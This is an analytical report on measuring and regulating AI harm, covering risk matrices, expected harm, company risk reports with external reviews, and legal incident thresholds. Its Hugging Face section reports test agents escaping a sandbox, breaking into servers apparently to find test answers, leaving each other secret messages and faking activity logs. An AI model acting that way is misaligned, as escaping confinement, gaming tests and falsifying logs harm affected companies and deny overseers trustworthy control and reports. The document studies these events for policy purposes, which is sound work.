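Risk B has the largest expected harm but the lowest rating. Probability and severity add up to 0.75 in all three rows, and every low risk on that line has a larger expected harm than every medium risk. The matrix ranks all of these pairs incorrectly, so it does worse than random guessing, which would get about half of them right.

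The blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through Cox's proof, points out that this kind of negative correlation isn't unusual. In the city's system, for example, late payments are common and mild, while evictions are rare and severe.

Matrices still have practical advantages. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises them but acknowledges that they are simple, that their traffic-light colours need little explanation, and that organisations have used them for decades. People also use them when they have little or no data. A group of officials can fill one in during an afternoon and discover that two departments disagree about how probable an eviction is, which may be more useful than the finished grid.

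Long use is weak evidence, though. Cox found that standards had encouraged organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. A review in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* found 30 papers that each demonstrated a risk matrix and promoted matrices as best practice. It lists further flaws, including "centering bias", people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, which would lead them to rate the worst risks closer to the middle.

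A matrix seems defensible for separating obviously grave risks from obviously trivial ones. When the difference is less obvious, the city would do better to write down its rough estimates of probability and severity, even if each is uncertain by a factor of ten, because other people can then multiply them properly.

### Why probability is hard to estimate for AI

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash because millions of similar cars drive on similar roads every year. AI systems rarely have such a record, and any record they do have goes out of date. If the city's supplier updates the model in March, the errors recorded in January came from a version no longer in use. The record also goes out of date if the city starts using the same software for a different benefit.

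Adversaries add a different problem because, unlike storms, they adapt to defences. A fraudster who learns that the system flags irregular pay slips will forge regular ones, so the past rate of fraud is a poor guide to next year's rate. Officials who become less vigilant because the measured rate is low may well cause it to rise.

Whether a wrong refusal leads to an eviction also depends on how the appeals office, the landlord and the tenant's relatives respond. Publishing an estimate can change the outcome too. If the city announces that it expects 40 evictions and hires more appeals staff in response, the estimate may turn out to be too high because the city acted on it.

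These problems are worst for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The city can at least define an eviction and count evictions afterwards, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

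### From a model's abilities to damage

One response is to trace how an ability could lead to damage before estimating anything. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) does this for six kinds of catastrophe, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these weapons, the path runs from a hazard (a model with the relevant abilities) to an event (the release of a dangerous agent) to a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it follows a direct path or arises from feedback loops.

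In this scheme the ability is the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve medicine or an attack. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, therefore measures only the first step toward harm. Chin maps the later steps without giving them numbers, while Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for numbers.

In an invented example, a benchmark shows that a new model can complete break-in tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Two experts see this result and estimate how much extra damage criminals will do with the model in a year.

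| Step | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks with the model | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that would succeed without it | 5% | 5% |
| Share that succeed with it | 6% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Extra expected damage | 1 million | 400 million |

The experts differ by a factor of 5 on attempts, 20 on the extra success rate and 4 on damage. None of these gaps is unreasonable, but they multiply to a factor of 400. The average of the two totals is about 200 million, almost exactly half of Expert B's figure, and Expert A's estimate barely affects it.

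The exercise produces a poor forecast, but it is useful because it shows that A and B disagree most about how much the model helps an attacker. A controlled trial, in which some people attempt practice attacks with the model and others without it, could narrow that disagreement. If A had ticked "moderate" on a matrix and B had ticked "severe", their answers would not have shown what to test.

### AI Harmonics: using only the order

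*AI Harmonics*, by contrast, tries to avoid using probabilities or amounts. It uses 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. In March and April 2024, experts recorded which groups each incident affected and what kind of harm it involved. Several annotations can describe the same incident.

The method then ranks the affected groups by severity, from 1 to 9. In the main example artists and content creators come lowest (1), followed further up by workers (5), users (6), vulnerable groups (7) and government (8), with the general public at the top (9). For each kind of harm, the method works out what share of the annotations falls on each group. It plots the running total of these shares against the rank divided by 9, and the area under the curve is the score. Since the curve consists of straight segments, the area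 simplifies to:

Score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

If half the annotations for a harm concern workers and half the general public, the average rank is 7 and the score is 0.72. A higher score means a higher priority.

| Kind of harm | Score | Range under all possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
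| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

*AI Harmonics* presents the scores as robust. After up to five swaps of randomly chosen neighbours in the order of groups, the rankings of harms still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original ranking. The harms with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same even with 80% of the annotations removed at random.

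The right-hand column of the table gives a different impression. Five swaps between neighbours leave most of the order in place, but people with different values might reverse it. Political harm scores 0.85 largely because the example ranks the general public and government highest, and another order would lower it to 0.13. The paper sensibly calls its order illustrative and invites users to supply their own, but its headline finding that political harm needs urgent attention depends heavily on a choice it doesn't defend.

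Averaging the ranks also assumes that every step between them is equal, which ordinal scales are supposed to avoid. Moving an annotation from users to vulnerable groups counts exactly as much as moving it from government to the general public. The score also does not measure concentration, although the paper describes it that way. A harm that fell only on artists would be as concentrated as possible but would score 0.06.

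The larger sacrifice is that the method ignores what happens to people, how many cases there are and how probable the harm is. Severity depends only on who is harmed, so if the city's tenants count as a vulnerable group, the wrong refusals score 0.72 whether they lead to a late payment or an eviction. The formula uses only shares within each kind of harm, so the number of cases doesn't affect the score. Human rights harms had the two highest counts for any group, 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but five other kinds of harm score higher. A regulator can use the method to see which kinds of harm tend to reach the groups it worries about most, but can learn little from it about how much harm there is.

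### Two assessors who agree on "low"

AI companies often express the risk of catastrophe in words. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes close to an expected-harm calculation without using numbers. It defines the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It divides misalignment into types and roughly judges how probable each type is, how much harm it could do and whether staff would stop it in time. It claims, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

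Readers have to convert words such as "unlikely" into numbers before they can multiply them. If "unlikely" means 10% to one reader and 1% to another, a chain of three unlikely steps has a probability of 1 in 1,000 for the first reader and 1 in a million for the second.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

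METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess, but largely for a different reason. Much of Anthropic's case depends on noticing trouble. It argues that its models probably can't hide misbehaviour well, so seeing no signs of it is evidence that little is wrong, and that staff would probably stop harm before it became catastrophic. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

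A reader can't tell from a "low" rating alone whether the next model's risk will also be low, because that depends on the reason for the rating. If the risk is low because current models can't do enough damage, a more capable model could raise it even if every safeguard stays in place. If it is low because monitoring works, it might stay low for longer.

The review is also limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

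Assessors can also agree on a risk rating but disagree about whether the evidence offered for it is adequate, or whether a warning threshold has been crossed. METR's reviews of another risk, that AI might automate research and development, show both. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

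### Rare catastrophes

An average is a good guide when an organisation faces many similar events and no single event dominates the total. Some AI harms don't meet these conditions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (2026), Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke report that the costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total and the costliest 10% for 57%.

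Their data fit both a Pareto distribution, in which huge losses remain possible, and a Pareto distribution with a cutoff, beyond which losses become much rarer. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $760,000 under the first distribution and about $10,000 under the second. The observed sessions aren't enough to determine which figure is closer, because the distributions differ in losses that nobody has seen yet.

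This also makes falling error rates less reassuring. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes that cost $10 each and one that costs $10,000, for a total of $20,000. A year later it makes 200 of the small mistakes and two of the large ones. The number of mistakes has fallen by about 80%, but the total cost has risen to $22,000. Scheurer and colleagues warn of the same pattern in current models, because training and tests mostly target common failures that do little harm.

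When a system can cause a rare catastrophe, its expected deaths per year may not match the deaths in any actual year. For example, one AI system might cause 20 deaths every year, while another that does the same job normally causes none but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of setting off a disaster that kills a million people. The second system's expected harm is 10 deaths a year, half that of the first, but in any given year it causes either no deaths or a million.

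Someone who decides by expected harm picks the second system. This method gives every death equal weight, whether it comes alone or with a million others, and lets us compare an unlikely disaster with an everyday harm. But the answer depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the second system's expected harm is 100 deaths and the choice reverses.

Expected value is more cautious under uncertainty than it may seem. If two equally credible experts estimate the probability at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 20,000. That gives about 50 expected deaths, which makes the first system the better choice. Taking the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten would have given 1 in 100,000 and the opposite decision. Much apparent disagreement about values may come from different ways of averaging experts' estimates.

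Someone who decides by precaution rules out the second system because its worst outcome is unacceptable and irreversible. An average is a good guide for a gambler who can keep playing, but a society may not recover well enough from a catastrophe to benefit from the good years. The UN's guide for companies similarly says that low probability alone doesn't justify neglecting a severe impact. Cotra reports that some researchers and industry leaders now consider loss of control urgent enough to slow AI development, although nobody can measure its probability well.

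Precaution also has a downside, which in this example is 20 deaths a year. It also requires a test of which catastrophes are credible, since a critic can imagine a disaster for almost any technology. Chin cites one analysis in favor of making catastrophe from superintelligent AI a research priority and another in favor of devoting resources to the risks of more ordinary software instead. Multiplying probability by severity can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether the path to catastrophe is real.

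A reasonable compromise is to use expected harm for frequent, reparable damage, such as late payments, and precaution where the damage would be irreversible and someone can describe, step by step, a plausible way it could happen. This doesn't settle how plausible the path must be. Some laws define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but these thresholds set only how large the harm must be, and someone still has to judge how likely it is.

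## Legal thresholds for incidents and catastrophic harm

A law can attach duties to harm by setting a threshold, such as more than 50 deaths. Whoever applies the law only has to establish whether an event crosses the threshold. They don't have to measure the total harm or compare different harms, for example by deciding how many late rent payments equal an eviction. The same duty applies to every event above the threshold and to none below it.

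Lawmakers have to choose what a threshold measures. Some texts on AI incidents use numbers of deaths and dollar amounts, while others list kinds of harm without figures. The EU's rules for the most capable models partly use computing power, which is not a measure of harm.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers the broadest definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm of at least one of these kinds:

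- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, such as a near miss, is an AI hazard rather than an incident.

The definition of an incident sets no minimum size. One injured person is enough, and financial loss counts as harm to property. A "serious" incident requires a death or serious harm of one of the listed kinds. A "disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website, experts and policymakers deliberated for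 more than 18 months and chose to leave countries this flexibility. Two countries could therefore adopt the same definitions and still collect reports of quite different events.

An annex to the definitions lists eleven dimensions of harm, including reversibility and recurrence, but the definition of an incident uses neither as a test. The annex also uses "harm" for both potential and actual damage. If the main definitions used the word that way, every hazard would be an incident.

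### Serious incidents and systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's "serious incident" resembles the OECD's. It covers harm that has occurred, and the deadline for reporting it depends on the kind of harm. Sidhu and colleagues give these limits:

| What the incident leads to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
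| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| A breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines make more sense as a ranking of the harms by urgency than by severity. A death is at least as grave as a power failure, but a fast report about a failing power grid may prevent further damage.

Only the infrastructure category requires irreversibility. Read literally, this requirement would leave very few cases in the category, because engineers can eventually repair most infrastructure. If a water company loses its control system for three days and then restores it, the disruption is serious but arguably reversible. It would count only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as serious illness.

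For fundamental rights, the OECD requires a "serious" violation or breach, but the Act doesn't use that word, so even a minor breach could count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how to apply these rules. For financial services, the law firm A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of rights incidents that companies would have to report.

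According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these deadlines apply to providers of high-risk systems, who report to national market surveillance authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products built on it. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that a model was among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A regulator can check that number before the model has harmed anyone, but it measures only the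 computation used in training, and a model trained with less may do more damage.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code keeps the deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds one of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. It leaves providers to define how much systemic risk is acceptable, so any numerical threshold for harm is set by the company.

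### California and New York

California's threshold is numerical. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

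- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

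| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the event must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

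A model's escape from control is reportable if it causes even one broken arm, while a cyberattack that costs $900 million and injures nobody probably isn't. The second row is ambiguous, though. If that attack could foreseeably have cost $2 billion, a lawyer might argue that the catastrophic risk materialised, even though the losses were smaller than feared.

The figures also produce odd results near the threshold. Serious injuries to 51 people would count as catastrophic, but 50 deaths would not. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, although it could easily be worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and killed nobody. The law doesn't add the two kinds of damage together, so applying it doesn't require putting a dollar value on a life.

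Lawmakers changed the threshold while drafting the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that required more than 100 casualties but allowed them to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September 2025, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the figure was 50 and only a single incident counted. Halving the number made the law stricter, but removing "scheme, or course of conduct" made it more lenient. Five linked attacks that each cost $300 million might have counted as one scheme under the earlier draft, but under the final text it could be argued that they are five incidents, each far below the threshold.

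New York made a similar exchange. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not require a single incident. Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which included these events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

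- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- the theft, escape or unauthorised use of a model
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls

The bill also banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original definitions with California's and dropped the ban on deployment. The 72-hour deadline remains, and the reporting duty takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

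The earlier version of the law would have required a developer to report a serious failure of its controls even if nobody was hurt, provided the failure showed an increased risk. Under the amended law, an event without any injury or catastrophic harm counts as a safety incident only if the model deceived its developer. Sidhu and colleagues make the earlier version sound narrower than it was by describing it as tying safety incidents to the thresholds for critical harm.

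### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Leading AI companies also define severe harm in their safety frameworks, which they revise often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 referred to large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity, without giving figures.

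OpenAI's monetary threshold is at least a hundred times as high as California's, but the two serve different purposes, so OpenAI's framework isn't necessarily weaker. OpenAI uses severe harm to choose which abilities to test for and guard against, so a model can trigger safeguards long before it kills anyone. In California, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require injury, death or, for a catastrophic risk, property damage to have occurred.

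When selecting risks to track, OpenAI also considered whether the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm that builds slowly and that people can stop along the way is a weaker candidate under this criterion. The criterion makes some sense because society has time to react to gradual harm, but that helps only if somebody notices the harm and acts.

### Four differences between the thresholds

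The texts can be compared by whether they include near misses, which harms they count, whether harm must be irreversible, and whether it must come from a single event.

| Threshold | Near misses | Harms | Irreversibility | Single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No, these are hazards | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Not required | No |
| AI Act serious incident | No | Death, health, infrastructure, rights, property, environment | Required for infrastructure | Not stated |
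| AI Act systemic risk | Covers possible harm | Health, safety, security, rights, society | Not required | No |
| SB 53 catastrophic risk | Covers possible harm | Death, serious injury, property | Not required | Yes |
| Critical safety incident in California and amended RAISE | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Death, injury, property | Not required | Only where it depends on catastrophic risk |
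| RAISE safety incident before amendment | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Death, serious injury, money, property | Not required | No |
| OpenAI severe harm, 2025 | Covers possible harm | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Considered when choosing risks | Not stated |

Rights appear only in the OECD and EU texts. The American laws define catastrophic harm by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a system that unlawfully denied a million people a fair hearing would not qualify under them unless it also caused enough of those harms.

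Reversibility is central to the UN's approach to severity but plays almost no part in these legal thresholds. The American texts treat a billion-dollar loss that an insurer repays within a month the same as one that nobody can repay.

### The housing-benefit system

No deaths appear in the figures for the city's case, but it still easily meets the OECD definition of an incident because the wrong refusals cause financial loss and may breach laws that protect fundamental rights. Because an incident can be a series of events, a single entry could cover all 2,000 refusals. If an official caught a wrong refusal before the letter went out, that would be a near miss and therefore a hazard.

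It is less clear whether this is a serious incident under the AI Act. The wrong refusals break housing benefit rules, but those are mostly national, and the Act refers to obligations under EU law. A tenant's lawyer would do better to argue that the system discriminates or violates data protection law. Of the 2,000 people wrongly refused, 1,800 have irregular pay. EU law doesn't protect people with irregular pay as such, but if most of them were women or belonged to an ethnic minority, the pattern could amount to indirect discrimination. The case would then resemble the loan approvals that A&O Shearman mention.

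An eviction might also bring the case within the Act's definition if the tenant became seriously ill while sleeping outdoors, because the wrong refusal would then have led indirectly to serious harm to health. To report the case, the provider would have to learn of the illness and connect it to the software, which seems unlikely unless the city followed up on the people it refused. The Commission expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for systems like this one to December 2027.

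This case doesn't come close to meeting California's threshold. Suppose each wrongly refused tenant waits three months for payments of $600 a month. The city withholds $3.6 million in total, and 278 cities with the same error rate would have to run the software for the total to exceed $1 billion. Even then, the refusals would be hundreds of thousands of separate decisions, which might not count as a single incident. The system probably isn't a frontier model either, and refusing benefits by mistake isn't one of the three kinds of conduct on the list.

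This isn't necessarily a defect in SB 53. The legislature wrote it for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models, and other laws deal with benefits. But anyone who used its threshold as a general measure of harm from AI would record no harm for the city or for the other 277.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test and had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody is known to have been injured.

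The event fits the OECD's definition of an incident fairly well, because the definition includes harm during development and harm from several interacting systems. Unauthorised access to a company's servers is plausibly harm to property, and if the datasets contained personal information, the access may also have breached people's rights. Whether the incident was serious depends on what the agents accessed and what the company and its customers lost.

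According to the news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow is a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency responsible for these reports. The agents had escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which are two of the kinds of conduct on the state's list. However, they had not caused the injuries or the billion dollars in damage needed to meet the threshold.

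That leaves deception, which requires no injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower than that. It covers deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Mission Local, citing an independent investigation by METR, reports that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the purpose of the test. The state would still have to find that it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law does not quantify.

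New York's original wording would have fit the case better. The agents did things no user had requested, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. If a regulator accepted this as evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours. Under the amended wording, regulators in New York would face the same questions as those in California.

Commentators disagree about whether the break-in was reportable under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it was but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. The texts allow for both views. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cyberattacks, so the break-in can qualify only through the harm it did to property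 or rights, whereas the code of practice sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many recent incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that incidents like this one are often international and likely to recur.

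Other American officials took a harsher view than California's emergency office. A coalition of state attorneys general contended that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly and that similar conduct could pose serious risks to the public, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The lawsuit describes OpenAI as a "public nuisance" because Bonta believes its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every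 major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

One California office thus found the event too small to report, while another considered it grave enough for a lawsuit. These positions are legally consistent because neither claim in the lawsuit requires proof that the break-in was a catastrophe. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and it has no minimum number of casualties. Bonta also relies on a consumer protection law that prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices. Without a fixed threshold, OpenAI could not have looked up in advance how much risk makes a testing programme a nuisance, and a court may take years to decide.

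### For and against fixed figures

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that people can apply it without agreeing about values. A developer can know before an event what it will have to report, and a court can count deaths. A threshold also limits favouritism, because an official can't easily excuse a well-connected company whose model has injured 60 people. It also keeps the number of reports manageable. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all the security breaches AI companies are involved in, which is a reasonable position for an office that has to review every report.

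SB 53 quantifies the severity of a risk but not its probability, for which it uses the words "foreseeable and material". Two developers could agree that a model might help to kill 1,000 people, put the chance at 1 in 10,000, and disagree about whether that is material. The billion-dollar threshold also depends on which losses are counted. After a cyberattack, one accountant might count only destroyed data and equipment, while another might add the cost of rebuilding systems and the loss of trade secrets, and their totals could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

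Critics also call such figures arbitrary, and the drafting history supports them. The number of casualties fell from 100 to 50 while the sum of money stayed at $1 billion. If the two halves of the threshold are meant to be equally serious, the implied value of avoiding one casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million. Lawmakers may not have intended this comparison. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but few people would abolish them for that reason. An arbitrary figure causes few problems if the cases just below it are unimportant or covered by another rule.

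Regulators could learn most from the cases that fall below reporting thresholds. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when the bill passed. Thresholds that high produce few reports until something terrible happens. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically track near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

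Diffuse harm is harder to capture. An AI medical assistant might recommend slightly wrong doses and cause 500 deaths in a year, one at a time, in different hospitals. These deaths would not meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties in a single incident. The OECD's definition could treat all 500 as one serious incident, because Perset and Aranda specifically allow for smaller incidents that accumulate. If the assistant were a high-risk system under the AI Act, the provider would have to report each death it could reasonably link to the software, but a hospital might never suspect the software in any particular case.

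A lawmaker could add a second threshold for the total harm a model does in a year. Harms from separate incidents would then count together, but someone would have to decide which deaths the model caused, and that requires a baseline for what would have happened without it. If the hospitals' doctors would have made the same mistake with 450 of these patients, the developer would argue that its product had caused only 50 deaths, too few to meet the threshold.

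The right kind of threshold probably depends on what it triggers. A ban on releasing a model can cost a company billions, so the company can fairly expect a precise test. A report costs little, so a broader and vaguer trigger seems acceptable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has asked California to go beyond reports and require companies to monitor new models for potentially serious incidents while still training and evaluating them.

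A vague trigger leaves the company to judge first whether an incident must be reported. In California's complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment without permission. Activity logs should show whether that happened, as long as the agents can't alter them, so the rule would not need a casualty figure or an estimate of catastrophic risk.

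## Whether different raters reach the same result

Two people can apply the same threshold, score or definition to the same system and get different results. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent assessors give a case the same rating. If it is low, a system's rating depends partly on who assessed it, and two cities' ratings may differ only because the cities employ different assessors.

### Correcting agreement for chance

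Suppose two assessors independently read the same 100 files of tenants whom the city wrongly refused, and mark the harm in each as severe or not severe. The table shows possible results for a sample with many severe cases and for one with few.

| | Many serious cases | Few serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both say severe | 30 | 2 |
| Only the first assessor says severe | 20 | 4 |
| Only the second assessor says severe | 10 | 4 |
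| Neither says severe | 40 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With many serious cases, the assessors agree on 70 files, but they would agree on some files even if they marked them at random. The first assessor calls 50% of the files severe and the second 40%. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "severe" for 20% of the files (0.5 × 0.4) and "not severe" for 30% (0.5 × 0.6), so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for two raters, measures how far they got beyond that:

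Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

When few cases are serious, the assessors agree on 92 files, but kappa is only 0.29 because two people who call nearly everything mild will agree most of the time, whatever the files contain. Ten files received a severe rating from at least one assessor, but only two received it from both. A city looking for its worst cases should care most about those ten files.

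Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordinal scale, it can also count a disagreement between "low" and "medium" as smaller than one between "low" and "very high". For the two samples above, it gives almost the same results as kappa.

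Measured agreement between raters can depend a good deal on the penalty for small disagreements. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.58 when the penalty rose in proportion to the gap between the scores and 0.73 when it rose with the square of the gap.

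Researchers don't agree on what counts as good agreement either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows Krippendorff's convention that firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80 and that values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) uses an older scale on which agreement is "substantial" from 0.61. A value of 0.65 would therefore count as substantial agreement on the older scale but be too low to support even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's convention.

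### What a low value can mean

Low agreement has several possible causes, and the statistic does not distinguish between them.

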